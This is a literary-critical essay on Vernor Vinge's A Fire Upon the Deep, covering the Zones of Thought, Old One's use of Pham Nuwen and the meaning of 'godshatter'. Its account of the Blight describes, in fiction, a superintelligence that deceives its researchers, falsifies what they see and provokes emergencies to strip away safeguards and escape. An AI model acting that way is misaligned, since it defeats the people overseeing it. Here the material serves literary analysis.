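# Godshatter: Pham Nuwen in Vernor Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep, and the word's later use for human values

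## The novel and its superintelligences

In Vernor Vinge's science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, godshatter means the fragments of knowledge and purpose that a dying superintelligence forces into a lesser mind. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used the word for human desires, which he saw as the many fragments left by evolution's selection for a single thing, reproductive success. Yudkowsky's meaning borrows its image from Vinge's, which makes little sense without some knowledge of the galaxy Vinge invented.

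Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. Tor published the novel in 1992, and Publishers Weekly, in its review *A Fire Upon the Deep*, judged it worth the six-year wait since his last book. In 1993 it won the Hugo Award for best novel, which science fiction fans vote on. It tied with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*, ahead of Kim Stanley Robinson's *Red Mars* and two other novels, according to the Hugo Awards' *1993 Hugo Awards*. Vinge later wrote a prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), and a sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011).

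### The Zones of Thought

Vinge had been writing about a technological "singularity", a point past which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), his characters sleep through one and emerge afterward. According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), his best guesses about the future pointed to a world that would be impossible to describe, and he used the Zones of Thought, the novel's setting, to get around this problem. The Zones put the indescribable minds in one part of the galaxy and leave the rest to creatures a reader can understand. The critic John Clute (2020), in his *Introduction* to a later edition, identifies Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) as a forerunner. In that novel, the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had been making everyone stupid.

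In the novel, minds, computers and starships can do more the farther they are from the galactic centre. The Unthinking Depths surround the core, and even simple automation fails there, as does human thought. The next region out is the Slow Zone, or Slowness, which contains Earth and is the birthplace of humanity. People think normally there, but nothing travels faster than light. The Beyond comes next, about four-fifths of the way out, and extends well above and below the galactic disc. Faster-than-light ships and messages work there, and millions of species trade, gossip and lie to one another over a network called the Known Net. The outermost Zone is the Transcend, which includes the far reaches of the spiral arms, most of what lies more than forty thousand light-years from the centre, and the space between the galaxies.

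Conditions also vary within a Zone. At the bottom of the Beyond, a starship travels only a light-year a day, and the headbands that link minds to computers farther up work poorly in the Beyond's middle region. Crossing a boundary can be fatal. Pham Nuwen, the human at the centre of the godshatter story, once joined a fleet of twenty ships heading inward from the Slow Zone, on the theory that any elder races must live near the core. One ship after another fell silent, some after computer failures and others after gross incompetence. Pham's own crew died because they tampered with the life support, and he guesses that their IQs had fallen to about 60 by then.

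The Powers, the superintelligent beings of the Transcend, are at the other end of the scale. Under the rule in Chapter 7 that keeps them there, most automation improves in the Beyond, but a truly superhuman mind can be built only in the Transcend. (The SF Encyclopedia is looser, allowing superhuman AIs in the Beyond.) The novel gives no mechanism for this rule. In a working note to the chapter, Vinge asks whether he has made the link between the Zones, faster-than-light travel and intelligence plausible enough, and a reader of the draft, "jrf", replies that he has not so far. Vinge also worried about the lower limit, conceding in another note, which he tagged as among the most urgent, that machines of human intelligence ought to be possible in the Slow Zone. His solution is that building one from scratch would take more computing time than civilizations there normally last. In June 1991 he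 added that he was not sure how serious the problem was.

Few Powers stay communicative for more than five or ten years before they lose interest, turn into something else or die. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian, thinks the most likely explanation is that intelligence brings change. Animals change at the pace of evolution, and a species like ours reaches the limits of its Zone in a few thousand years. In the Transcend, change can come so fast that it destroys the creators of the new mind.

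In Chapter 8 Ravna compares the Zones to an ocean. People in the Beyond and below live in the abyss, and the Powers live on the surface, superior but unable to reach down effectively, though they do fish and sometimes poison the upper levels. Ravna thinks that without this protection, minds of human grade would probably not exist. Products from the top, such as antigravity fabric and sapient devices, also drift down. Nobody in the Beyond can make them, but they still work there. The godshatter plot requires both that Powers cannot live in the Beyond and that their products can enter it.

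### How the Blight wakes

Vinge (1992), in *Prolog*, begins with an archive on a moon-like planet just inside the Transcend, lost to the networks for perhaps five billion years. A small company of "archaeologist programmers" finds it. They come from Straumli Realm, a young human civilization near the top of the Beyond. They settle in with their families, name the place the High Lab and hope to get rich. The researchers follow the archive's recipes, building data structures and then a local network faster than anything at home. Step by step, their own computers become front ends to the machines the recipes call for. The network becomes superintelligent almost without their noticing. This superintelligence is the Blight, a Power that has lived before and means to recover what it once ruled.

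Pham later asks why the researchers, who knew the dangers and worked far from home, didn't stop as soon as anything deviated from the records. Blueshell, an alien trader, answers that nobody can properly examine such recipes except by running them in the Transcend, and that the recipes become sentient when run on machines of the recipes' own design. Ravna then describes how such an outbreak usually goes. The new devices leak onto the laboratory's network and falsify what the staff see, so that cautious people look incompetent, false emergencies seem to require more powerful equipment, and each new round comes with fewer safeguards. She is guessing from similar cases, but the prologue confirms her main point, since the Blight feeds the humans lies on every camera and in every message from home.

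Copies of two of the researchers, Sjana and Arne, are running on the network. The copies notice that they still exist, though the Blight should have found and erased them within hours. One of them infers that the humans have uncovered something else in the archive along with the Blight, possibly an antidote. The copies and the originals conspire separately to get it out.

The humans put their children in coldsleep aboard a freighter and refit an armed frigate. The Blight sees through their excuses but lets them continue because it still has uses for them. Seconds before it is ready to spread, it checks their databases one last time and finds an inventory entry for a quantum data container, loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. It immediately attacks the frigate with the only tool available, a communications laser. It sweeps the laser over the hull until one sensor responds, then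 uses that sensor to get into the ship's software and wreck the jump to faster-than-light travel. The frigate blows up, while the freighter escapes almost unnoticed.

That is its mistake, because the freighter carries Countermeasure, the device that can destroy the Blight. For much of the book, nobody aboard or in pursuit knows quite what the device is. In the first chapter of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a girl on the ship, Johanna Olsndot, overhears a parent say that they are somehow carrying the answer to the evil they started. Blueshell hears a different rumour, that the ship holds the last pieces of the Blight's own recipe, removed before anyone could build them in. The Blight considers that the cargo could be a lost source of strength or a poison, and thinks poison more likely. The freighter lands on a world of medieval technology at the bottom of the Beyond, whose natives, the Tines, are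 doglike animals that think as packs. The parents die soon after landing, and Johanna and her younger brother Jefri end up in the hands of rival rulers.

### Old One, Ravna, Pham and the Riders

The other half of the plot starts at Relay, a communications hub and archive in the middle of the Beyond. A commercial body called the Vrinimi Organization runs Relay, and Ravna, its only human employee, works there as an apprentice, twenty thousand light-years from her home at Sjandra Kei. As a girl she dreamed of emigrating to Straumli Realm and perhaps becoming a god. She gave up that ambition because of her courses in "Applied Theology", the study of how to deal with Powers and survive.

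In chapter 6 of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Ravna's employers classify the disaster as a "Class Two perversion", an explicitly malevolent Power of a kind that appears about once a century and normally lasts about ten years. Other Powers take an interest in these perversions, and one has sent a ship five metres across to seek information about the outbreak and the species that caused it. The Power will pay well for a living human, but Ravna refuses to be that human.

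Relay's marketing department calls this Power Old One. The name is partly a joke, since the Power has been in contact for only eleven years, but that is old for a Power. Vrinimi's staff believe it is of a type that is rarely malicious, but it is a difficult customer. It uses nearly five percent of Relay's entire capacity and accounts for ninety percent of remote visits to the archive. Old One will use Pham Nuwen and will be killed by the Blight.

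Pham volunteers and goes in Ravna's place. Vrinimi revived him from a frozen wreck that came from the Slow Zone. He remembers being the youngest child of a king on Canberra, a human colony that had fallen back to medieval conditions. Interstellar traders called the Qeng Ho took him away at thirteen, and he rose to command ships and subfleets, losing everything more than once on wild explorations. By his own count he has lived sixty-seven years, not including coldsleep. His memory has gaps, and he stops short whenever a story reaches one. He has already gone from medieval prince to star traveller and from the Slow Zone to the Beyond, and he sees no reason why the Transcend should not be next. Ravna thinks he is an arrogant fool, but she soon falls in love with him.

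The pair get their lead from Blueshell and Greenstalk, two Skroderiders, or Riders, who have heard roughly where the refugee ship was heading. A Rider looks like a small ornamental tree in a six-wheeled cart. The cart, called a skrode, gives the Rider mobility and short-term memory. The Riders' ancestors stayed rooted in one place, but the race has used skrodes for more than a billion years. Blueshell and Greenstalk are mates and traders who own a modest freighter, the *Out of Band II*, and all four eventually set out in it after the refugee ship.

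### The annotated edition

The comments Vinge wrote in his drafts are unusual evidence of what he intended. He borrowed the practice from programming, and from 1979 he started a line with a caret to mark it as a comment that should not print. Vinge explains in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that by the time of this novel, such comments made up about a quarter of the manuscript. He searched them by tag, argued with himself in them, and copied in the remarks of friends who read the drafts.

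The notes reached the public because Brad Templeton, whose company ClariNet ran an early internet newspaper, wanted to sell all the 1993 Hugo nominees as one electronic anthology. In *eBook Publishing (Way too far ahead of the curve)*, Templeton recalls putting it together in about six weeks. The CD-ROM sold about 1,500 copies and broke even; perhaps a dozen people paid to download the online version. In his announcement, Templeton said the notes ran to 70,000 words and admitted that some were quite mundane. Tor reissued the annotated text as an e-book with a 2002 copyright date, and the notes are known from these two editions.

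John Regehr, in *A Fire Upon The Deep — Retrospective and E-book*, counted about 1,500 notes and found roughly a tenth of them interesting. Many of the rest concern spelling, typesetting or drafts that no longer exist. Christopher Meadows, in a 2003 review of the e-book, calls "annotated" a slightly misleading word. Apart from a few later additions, the notes are messages Vinge wrote to himself while working on the novel, and some refer to characters who are no longer in the story.

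The plot changed a great deal after the first draft, in which Straumli Realm was a warlike empire that released the Blight to avoid losing a war, and Ravna was a secret agent who hired an alien named Yrdnalf Scrubscooey. Vinge wrote that version as far as the fall of Relay, judged it too weak and rewrote all the Relay scenes, with Ravna as a Vrinimi employee and Pham as he appears in the published book. A note about Relay may therefore refer to the earlier draft, which had a different hero.

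Vinge warns that the notes are cryptic, repetitive and inconsistent, and that later books may contradict them. The tag FRAG marks text that was waiting for a place in the manuscript or had been cut from it, and he says it may conflict with the story. NO and TUF mark suggestions he did not follow. A date applies to only some part of its note, and chapter numbers are unreliable because he rearranged the chapters. In 1993 he went over all the notes to make them clearer and added replies to points readers had raised, so an undated remark could be hindsight. In the notes, the Blight is born on 23 June 15988, but Vinge picked that date so his calendar software would work, and says only that the story happens at least fourteen thousand years from now. Meadows puts it at 38,000.

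In some notes Vinge is guessing about his own plot. The prologue leaves the Blight sure that it has no enemies, yet later it is hunting for what escaped. In June 1991 Vinge wrote that it had "apparently" realized offstage that it had been fooled, then wondered whether it was merely looking for other copies of Countermeasure, then saw an objection to that as well. This is good evidence that he had noticed the gap, but not of how the gap should be explained. Where a note and the printed novel disagree, the novel takes precedence, and a note is most reliable when something Vinge published agrees with it. For instance, beside the scene in which Pham meets the Riders, he remarks that Pham is "both VSV's foil and Old One's" (VSV are Vinge's initials), and for almost the same purpose. The 1993 introduction supports the first half of this remark, since Vinge says there that Pham gave him a direct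 witness to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the Powers. Evidence for the second half has to come from what Old One does with Pham in the story.

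## How Pham Nuwen is made and used

Pham Nuwen was a late addition to *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Over the Christmas break of 1987–88, before Vinge knew the details of the novel's plot, he wrote "The Blabber", a novella that uses the Zones and the Tines and is set after the novel. He then took leave from teaching for the academic year 1988–89 and drafted most of the novel in about twelve months. The chapters on the Tines' World went smoothly, but Ravna's were "enormously difficult". In that draft, her helper was Yrdnalf Scrubscooey, a humanoid from Vrinimi.

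Vinge calls this version unacceptably weak. He doesn't list its faults, but what he says the rewrite gained suggests what they were. Putting Ravna on Vrinimi's staff let him present the background much more easily. Replacing Scrubscooey with Pham gave him a direct witness to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the Powers. A secret agent and a humanoid from Relay would both have been at home in the Beyond, with little reason to explain it to each other and probably no first-hand knowledge of what lay above or below. Pham comes from below and needs almost everything in the Beyond explained to him. He also made possible a romance that Vinge felt able to describe.

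Pham is a compromised witness, though. He knows the Slow Zone and the Depths from memories that may be forged, and the Powers from having been the instrument of one. Vinge keeps this from new readers in his 1993 introduction, where he says only that the improvement came from having Pham be "what he is".

### The man from the wreck

The first account of Pham's origin comes in chapter 6 from Grondr Vrinimikalir, who runs Vrinimi's marketing department, which is also its intelligence service. He tells Ravna about a dredge, a ship some thirty thousand years old that had gone deep into the Slow Zone and spent ten thousand years in the Unthinking Depths. It had reached Relay's junkyard a little over a century earlier. Its cargo included the remains of a human crew, frozen in pieces, from a derelict at the bottom of the Slow Zone. Vrinimi sold most of the cargo, catalogued the rest and forgot about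 it. After the disaster at Straumli Realm, the staff looked again and found that one of the bodies had been wrongly catalogued and was almost intact. They repaired it with parts from the others and produced a living man.

At this stage Vrinimi takes the credit for Pham, but some details are odd even before its claim collapses. The error came to light at about the time a Power was asking to buy a live human. In chapter 7, the revival is a near miracle for Middle Beyond technology. Ravna looks up the anthropology of Old Earth and finds that red hair and eyefolds both existed there, though rarely in the same person, and that Pham's smoky grey skin would have been remarkable. She attributes this to human evolution since Earth, but the several bodies that went into him suggest another explanation.

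When Ravna meets him, Pham has been awake for more than thirty days, much of it spent in crash courses. His story begins in a castle on Canberra, where his aunts and uncles were scheming to murder him while he trained to kill them first. Three Qeng Ho ships came to trade, expecting better technology than they found. Canberra could not resupply them, so two stayed behind and the third left with Pham as a hostage, in a deal his father thought was a clever trick. The crew considered freezing him and dumping him at the next stop, seeing no use for a boy who believed in one flat world and knew only swordplay. He schemed against them, and by his account only luck saved them. As an adult he spent decades at a time in coldsleep between stars, then a year or two in each port, selling goods and information that might be dangerously out of date. Whole generations on the trade routes thought he was a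 genius, and others used his name to mean a fool.

Everyone attributes the gaps in Pham's memory to his accidental freezing after a violent death, since the chemical basis of memory does not survive that kind of freezing well. His teachers have coached him to start with memories he still has and work sideways toward the missing ones. When he recovers his memory of the voyage toward the galactic core, he first says that he can't remember the captain's name, and calls the captain "her". Then he corrects himself, because he would never have served under a woman, and goes on with a male captain. In the notes, Vinge reminds himself to ask around about the consequences of "this Captain mystery". Either freezing damage or badly joined false memories could produce such a slip, and the accident would explain any detail a forger had left out.

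Pham tells Ravna that he has learned a great deal without experiencing any of it, which would be a perfect arrangement if Vrinimi wanted to trick him. He has therefore taught himself to use the library, questioned employees all over the Docks, and insisted on talking to someone like Ravna, whose reactions nobody could fully plan. Grondr allows this because he thinks Pham will trust Vrinimi more after hearing the worst from her. Pham's precautions are sensible, but they all guard against Vrinimi. He doesn't consider that the rest of his memory, like his crash courses, could be of things he never experienced.

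### A willing sale

He is still eager to go. When Ravna tells him that human worlds would marvel at him and that he could ask for whatever he wanted if he stayed in the Beyond, he answers that he has already asked for passage to the Transcend and thinks Vrinimi can provide it. His consent ought to let Ravna do her job with a clear conscience, but she thinks he has no idea what he is consenting to. She imagines his mind spread across a million "death cubes", running simulations of human nature. One of Vinge's readers asked what death cubes were, and Vinge left the phrase unexplained.

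That image is about as close as these chapters come to a problem that bothered Vinge in the notes. A being that can run simulations of a person can presumably copy one. In a note to chapter 7, tagged as both important and a problem, he says he has to discuss somewhere the possibility of copying Pham. In a note to chapter 8, he wants to raise the possibility that the Power could make a good copy of Pham and then return him. He dropped both ideas, on 11 and 12 June 1991. The second would have weakened Ravna's case considerably, because if Old One needed only a copy, Pham could satisfy the Power's curiosity and still come home.

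In his note, Vinge also asks why the Powers should be interested in Pham in particular, when Sjandra Kei, which is full of humans, was no more than three weeks' flight away. He answers that Pham, of course, turns out to be a setup. On this reading, Old One planted Pham to be offered for sale, rather than happening upon a rare specimen. The note is undated and may belong to Vinge's tidying-up of 1993, but it agrees with what Grondr says in chapter 9. It doesn't show whether Pham's memories are real, since Old One could have arranged for Vrinimi to find him whether it had invented his past or recovered it.

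Another clue is how much data Old One sends to Relay. While the sale is pending, Grondr complains that the Power sends almost as much as it takes out, which Ravna finds weird. A customer who only wanted to read the archive would have little to send, but one operating a body at Relay would need traffic in both directions. Vinge's note on the line gives a more practical reason for keeping it, though. Without the traffic toward Relay, readers would ask why Vrinimi didn't just offer to ship Old One a copy of the whole archive.

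### An evening at the Wandering Company

The first long outing the novel shows Old One taking in Pham's body is in chapter 8, and on a first reading it looks like a date. Ravna takes Pham around the Docks, Relay's vast floating port, and they reach a traders' bar called the Wandering Company. When she suggests talking to some traders from the High Beyond, he holds her back, looks around as if for a familiar face, and says he would like to find some other humans first. Ravna tells him that there are none, and that the friends she has mentioned, Egravan and Sarale, are not human. He looks vulnerable for a moment. She attributes his request to a gap in his education and feels sorry for him.

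Just before this exchange, Vinge asks in a note whether the change in Pham's character is too jarring, "even though it is explained later". Two of his readers told him it wasn't. A news item at the end of the chapter helps date the change. In it, Windsong, a rival communications company, complains that Vrinimi has been taking its main transceivers out of public service for a single customer in the Transcend. Vrinimi had already reserved one transceiver, R00, for this customer. It withdrew R01 at 27 seconds after midnight, around the time Pham and Ravna entered the bar, then R02 at 02:50, and R03 and R04 at 03:12. By then Old One had more than sixty percent of Relay's capacity, up from at most five percent in the weeks before. Pham and Ravna leave the bar some time after 02:30 and spend the night together at her apartment, so the demand rises sharply at about the time they are alone. Vinge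 planned the match, at least in outline. At the start of the chapter he reminds himself to make the times fit the later news item.

At a table upstairs they find Blueshell and Greenstalk with three humanoid clients, who blame humans for the Straumli disaster and for ruining their business. One of the three throws a drink at the table in front of Ravna. Pham catches it before she understands what is happening, sets it down and leans slightly toward the thrower. He says nothing, and the humanoids leave. He then asks the Riders why the Straumli researchers didn't simply stop their experiment, and Blueshell explains at length. Pham seems as ignorant as ever to Ravna, but more diplomatic, and she is impressed by how well he draws the Riders out. The conversation turns to the refugee ship, which the Riders have discussed only in private with people at Vrinimi who didn't believe them.

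Vinge's remark that Pham is a foil for both Vinge and Old One appears beside this scene, in which Pham's simple questions get others to explain things. Vinge needs Blueshell's lecture to teach the reader how an archive can be dangerous, though he worried in another note that the conversation was too talky. Old One is investigating the Straumli disaster, and Pham's ignorance gets two near-eyewitnesses to talk. According to Greenstalk, less than an hour after the conversation the Riders hear that a main transceiver will search for the refugees' signal. She thanks Ravna for using her influence, but the transceiver turns out to be Old One's.

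Vinge was less sure why a Power would need a body physically present. In a note to chapter 7, he suggests that eavesdropping from the Transcend might be exponentially hard, which would explain why "Pham's controller" doesn't just listen. He saw at once that this would make Relay's contact with another galaxy, Fornax, implausible. He later cut Fornax from the book but still didn't include the explanation.

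It is harder to tell what Pham himself notices during all this. The chapter is told from the point of view of Ravna, who doesn't know anyone else is present, and nothing Pham says or does suggests that he feels an intrusion. At her window he sees the whole galaxy for the first time, catches his breath and speaks a few sing-song syllables in a language she doesn't know. He says he has spent his life in one tiny clump of it. A little later he shivers and admits that there are things he doesn't know that could kill him, or worse. She is pleased that common sense has won. These reactions could be Pham's own feelings, which Old One allowed through, or a performance for her benefit, and the chapter doesn't show which.

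### Grondr's second account

The next morning, in chapter 9, Grondr calls Ravna in disarray to assure her that Vrinimi had nothing to do with it and was deceived until a couple of hours ago. Old One had been rewriting the junkyard's records. Vrinimi has recovered a clean backup from a branch office, and it confirms only part of the earlier story. The dredge really did find a wrecked human ship with human body parts in it, but nothing that Vrinimi could have revived. Old One must have "mixed and matched" the parts. Looking back, Vrinimi can match Old One's early requests with its break-in at the junkyard. When Vrinimi confronted Old One and came close to threatening its ship, Old One seemed amused and backed off.

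When Ravna concludes that Pham is just a robot, Grondr corrects her. Pham is human, and his memories let him operate on his own, but when Old One buys full bandwidth he is wholly an "emissary device", a body through which the Power sees and acts. Old One also uses him to get around the rule that keeps the Powers out of the Beyond. Its mind stays in the Transcend, and only the signals and a human body are at Relay.

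Ravna has never been so angry and so frightened at once. She has slept with a man while a Power was controlling him, and she thinks about consequences she can no longer undo. Though horrified, she also has a thought she considers incredibly silly. She has spent eight hours face to face with a Power, which would make a textbook chapter, and nobody at Sjandra Kei can claim anything like it.

Grondr is the first to suspect that Pham's memories are fake, but he has less evidence than he suggests. He first says that *perhaps* Old One fabricated them by extrapolating from human cultural data in the archives. Moments later he refers to Pham's "fake memories" as though the matter were settled. The evidence he has recovered concerns only the records and the body parts.

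### The evidence about his past

Several things support him. Old One had already forged records and assembled a body, so it had the skill and was willing to deceive. For weeks it had been reading the archive from which it could have taken the material. Canberra sounds to Ravna much like medieval Nyjora, the world from which all the humans in the Beyond descend and the setting of the adventure stories she loved as a girl. At the bar she reflects that after a lifetime of romantic fiction she has met her first hero. A Power that composed a man out of human culture might well produce someone like that. The captain who changes sex partway through a sentence also fits the idea that the Power made him up.

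On the other hand, the clean backup confirms that there was a human ship of Slow Zone design, with human dead aboard. Grondr says the remains contained nothing Vrinimi could have revived, but a Power might have recovered much more. Men ruled the Canberra of Pham's stories, which would be odd if it were copied from Nyjora, the matriarchy from which all the humans of the Beyond come. Nobody in the Beyond had heard of the Qeng Ho before Pham described them, so Old One can't have copied them from a well-known history, though it could have invented them.

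That last point is evidence for neither side, because it also means that nobody can check. The Qeng Ho, if they exist, are thousands of light-years away in the Slow Zone. In a note to chapter 7, Vinge imagines a corroborating source, a Qeng Ho newsgroup on the Known Net "probably started by Old One", but adds that even that could be a lie. Old One could have planted almost all the evidence at Relay, including Pham's sincerity, so none of it can serve as a check on Old One. Pham can believe every word of his story without its being true. If Old One wrote his memories, it may also have written his wish to reach the Transcend, which would make his consent to the sale count for very little.

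Pham hears of this from Ravna in an argument. In chapter 15 of Vinge's novel, she asks him to get Old One's help in rescuing the refugees, who may have a weapon against the Blight. She knows that he is on "detached duty", with nobody operating him directly, but he still refuses and gives Old One's opinion as his own, saying that the Blight is a nuisance which will destroy itself. She retaliates by telling him that his Qeng Ho past is a mishmash from the archives and that he can't trust his own memories. His confidence flickers, and then he scoffs and walks out. Ravna has no new evidence. Grondr only said "perhaps", but she states it as certain because she is furious with Old One and Pham is the only part of it she can reach, as she more or less admits to herself later. Her words still make him doubt his past, and on the voyage, in chapter 22, he is afraid that the Qeng Ho are an implanted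 lie.

### Old One speaks openly

The next time Old One uses him, it makes no effort to pass for Pham. Some weeks after the quarrel, Ravna and the Riders hold a beach party at the Docks to celebrate their coming departure. Pham walks up and says he owes her an apology. She is touched and apologizes too. Then, with a glassy stare, he asks whether the "big boys" have wars. Blueshell, who is often forgetful, asks who this is, and the question makes Ravna look at her dataset, the small computer she carries. It has been showing the status of Relay's transceivers since Pham arrived, and a single customer has seized three of them.

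Old One greets Ravna as an old acquaintance and is sorry that it "can't be charming tonight". The apology is the best evidence in these chapters about the night at the Wandering Company, because it implies that the charm Ravna fell for then was at least partly Old One's. It says it is relying on "this thing's underlying instincts" because it is busy trying to stay alive. Under the strain, Pham drools, stumbles, chokes on his laughter and can't keep his eyes on her. When Ravna demands to know what is happening to Pham, Old One answers in Pham's voice that it is making room.

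Vinge saw a problem with this kind of messenger, and wrote in a note that Ravna and the Riders need some reason to believe the speaker is Old One and not the Blight masquerading as Old One. The transceiver readings show only that somebody has bought the link. The speaker's warnings are a stronger reason, because they prove correct within minutes. Old One tells them that the Blight has slipped a few grams of a destructive agent into Relay over several weeks, and that they may survive if they move fast and avoid antigravity. Old One has already called their ship down to them. The port, which hangs on antigravity fabric a thousand kilometres above the planet, starts to break up. Hundreds of people who try to fly to safety fall to their deaths. Ravna remembers the advice in time and makes for higher ground on foot.

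Vinge first shows Pham coming back to himself when Old One lets go of him. As the Blight kills Old One, the Power forces the last gift it promised into Pham. Its smile leaves his face. He looks full of wonder, then increasingly terrified, and he screams once before he collapses. He is aware of what is happening this time, however much he noticed on the earlier occasions.

When Ravna hoists Pham onto her back, she feels cavities under his shirt where there should be flesh. In a note, Vinge presumes that they held receiver equipment and asks why Vrinimi never noticed it, which he thought would be a problem even without the gruesome use he makes of it here. Vrinimi had supposedly patched Pham together from spare parts, so it ought to have known what was in his back. Old One had fooled Vrinimi's staff about the remains before, which might explain how they missed the equipment at first, but by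 then Grondr had known for weeks that Pham was an emissary device.

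## What godshatter does to Pham during the voyage

Old One dies in the Transcend, thousands of light-years from the beach where it apologizes through Pham's mouth. The novel never shows the fight, but Old One says that something very old and very big is eating it alive. It had thought the Blight was pitiful and couldn't kill another Power in a billion years. It explains that Powers do struggle with one another, but normally gain so much from cooperating that it didn't take the threat seriously.

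The attack on Relay happens at the same moment. Almost four thousand ships bypass Relay's defenders, and the main transceivers, which link Old One to Pham, vaporize one after another. Old One calls the attack a diversion. A posting on the Known Net, which Vinge dates to twelve days later, also treats the loss of Relay as less important than the murder in the Transcend. Shortly before the attack the Blight had stopped growing, and the usual opinion was that it was settling into middle age. In June 1991 Vinge wrote that the reason for the slowdown wasn't clear to him, unless the Blight was planning its attack on Old One. Pham, who was part of Old One at the time, remembers the murder as a very "personal" one. This suggests that the Blight got inside Old One's mind, but Vinge doesn't show the method.

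### The transfer and its name

As Old One dies, it pushes everything it can into Pham. He stops breathing and has no pulse. The ship's automated surgeon revives him and replaces the muscle that Old One's receiver equipment had displaced. After that he can dress and feed himself, but he spends the first weeks of the voyage on the bridge, unshaven, staring at the stars and saying nothing that makes sense.

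Pham first speaks sensibly in chapter 21, and his words come from his past on Canberra rather than from Old One's plans. Ravna wants to send the Tines instructions for inventions they could build before the ship arrives. She raises her voice so that Pham will hear, since a man from medieval Canberra should know about such things. He turns from the window and says "Guns and radios." When she asks why, he answers that it worked on Canberra, and goes back to looking at the stars.

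When they talk properly in chapter 22, Pham tells Ravna that she can't help the dead. He says that to Old One, people are happy automatons running trivial programs, and that they can't discover this from the inside. Ravna replies that every practical philosophy in the Beyond accepts that self-awareness is an illusion, and that the same must be true of the Powers. Pham objects that Old One could make devices like the two of them. This doesn't answer her, because a being could build people and still be wrong about itself.

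Pham says his head is full of Old One's memories. They are far larger than his own, and he can follow even their emotions only as crude versions of joy, wonder or fear. He does understand a little of what Old One thought of Ravna. It liked her much as a person likes a favourite dog, was amused that she was slightly manipulative, and wished her well. Pham senses that the memories hold more insight into this one woman than he has gained in his whole life, but he can't understand most of it. He also realizes that part of the deadness he feels is grief for Old One.

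Ravna works out what happened from Pham's description of Old One's last moments. He says he felt like cheap luggage, with Old One stuffing ten kilos into a nine-kilo sack and knowing that it hurt. She suggests that Old One was downloading. Pham objects that there isn't room in him to be superhuman. She agrees that Old One can't have been trying to survive in him, because a human brain can't store a Power. But she had begged it to help with the voyage, and once it was under attack it had a reason to help. She concludes that it jammed "plans and automation" into Pham, so much that he nearly died and can't make sense of it. She has read about such cases, called godshatter, in Applied Theology, which she studied as a girl. She considers the literature as much legend as fact.

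By this definition, godshatter is neither a copy of the dead Power nor a message from it. Pham immediately wonders why, if Old One filled him with good advice, it didn't simply tell him, and why he finds only dark, sharp-edged shapes inside. Ravna has no answer, but as they talk, it comes to him that the Blight is probably billions of years old and that something aboard the refugee ship could make a difference to it. He seems unable to consult what Old One gave him, though results sometimes surface. He tells Ravna that if she is right, this may be the most human he will ever be, and the rest of the godshatter will eventually come "exploding out" and make him Old One's robot at the Bottom of the Beyond.

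Vinge may have first thought of "godshatter" as a chapter title. He put it in a list of possible titles, noted that it was also a term to work into the rest of the story, and wondered whether to spell it "god's shatter" or "god-shatter".

Ravna tells Pham about a star system called Gods' Doom to show him that others have been through something similar. A million years ago it lay in the Transcend, and a party of Powers was visiting when the Zone boundary surged and left the system twenty light-years deep in the Beyond. No larger surge is firmly on record. Some of the Powers decayed into ruins and rust, and others were reduced to human-level minds. When Pham asks what happened to them, Ravna hesitates, takes his hand and tells him he can look it up. A moment later she admits that the survivors of such disasters sometimes destroy themselves.

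Gods' Doom is only a loose precedent for Pham, because its survivors were Powers who had lost nearly everything, while he is a man with far too much added to him. It shows that a remnant of a Power can exist at human scale, but not that the remnant can carry out the Power's plans.

Chapter 33 has a better example in the Dirokimes, an ancient race who lived at Sjandra Kei long before humans. Some of their colonies in the Transcend became Powers, and something once came back. It resembled a mentally crippled Dirokime, but what it knew and did changed their whole society. The Dirokimes called him Fentrollar. He founded their dream habitats and Old Religion, and after more than a hundred thousand years they still disagree about whether he was a gift or a curse. Ravna admits that he may not be a happy example.

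### Fugue

The months after that conversation are the happiest of the voyage. In chapter 25, Pham learns Samnorsk, Ravna's language, and builds powered armour in the workshop, often with Blueshell's help. He sets the bridge displays to show a castle hall with a fireplace, and he and the Riders trade stories there in the evenings. But his head still hasn't cleared, and he calls it "god's own crowded attic".

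By chapter 33, Ravna sees Pham sit for hours in front of the tracking display, or scan the library and the news faster than any human could consciously read. Pham explains that the godshatter is studying the ships chasing them, to find out who owns each one and what it can do. He doesn't know the details, because his self-awareness is "on vacation" at those times. His whole mind becomes a processor for the programs Old One loaded. A few hours of this fugue might produce one instant of thought at a Power's level, and he doesn't remember it.

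Vinge doesn't say how long Pham's brain takes to do one second of Old One's thinking, but if it took three hours, the ratio would be about eleven thousand to one. Pham is aware of very little of this thinking. He comes out of a fugue with a conviction, or finds that he has put marks on the display. He once admits to Ravna that he doesn't understand some of his own annotations.

The Net posting about Relay, which considers how the Blight could control people far below the Transcend, helps explain why Old One would leave programs behind. A message takes about five milliseconds to pass between systems a couple of light-years apart, but can take several minutes if it has to go through relay points. This normally makes moment-by-moment control impractical in the Middle Beyond. A Power that wants to possess someone there must set up much of the control in that person's mind beforehand, and must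 also supply bulky equipment. Old One had run Pham as a puppet at Relay only by buying enormous capacity and putting receivers in his back. A dead Power can't send anything, so all of the control has to be in place already.

Pham thinks he is still in charge of himself. He tells Ravna that the godshatter hasn't taken him over in the way the Blight takes over Riders, though he acknowledges with a weak smile that a man in his position would say so anyway. He calls the godshatter a very narrow thing that isn't alive and in some ways may not be very smart. He says that for everyday work such as piloting, there is "just good old Pham Nuwen".

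Pham is guessing, since he has no memory of the fugues and can judge the programs only by what they leave behind. Vinge kept him ignorant on purpose. In one note, Vinge considers letting Pham mock the absurd speculations on the Net, then rejects the idea because Pham understands godshatter too little, and suggests using the news to show his bewilderment instead. Pham says the programs run during the fugues and that he is himself the rest of the day, but his behaviour toward the Riders makes that hard to believe.

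### The quarrel over the Riders

Almost five months into the voyage, the ship's failing drive forces a stop for repairs at an old trading system called Harmonious Repose. Pham is wary from the start. While they are docked, he counts twenty warships nearby and wonders whether the local traders are as frightened as they seem. Then the Blight takes over Greenstalk through her skrode and learns from her where the refugee ship is. Pham destroys the skrode, but Greenstalk survives and slowly recovers with a small, wheelless replacement.

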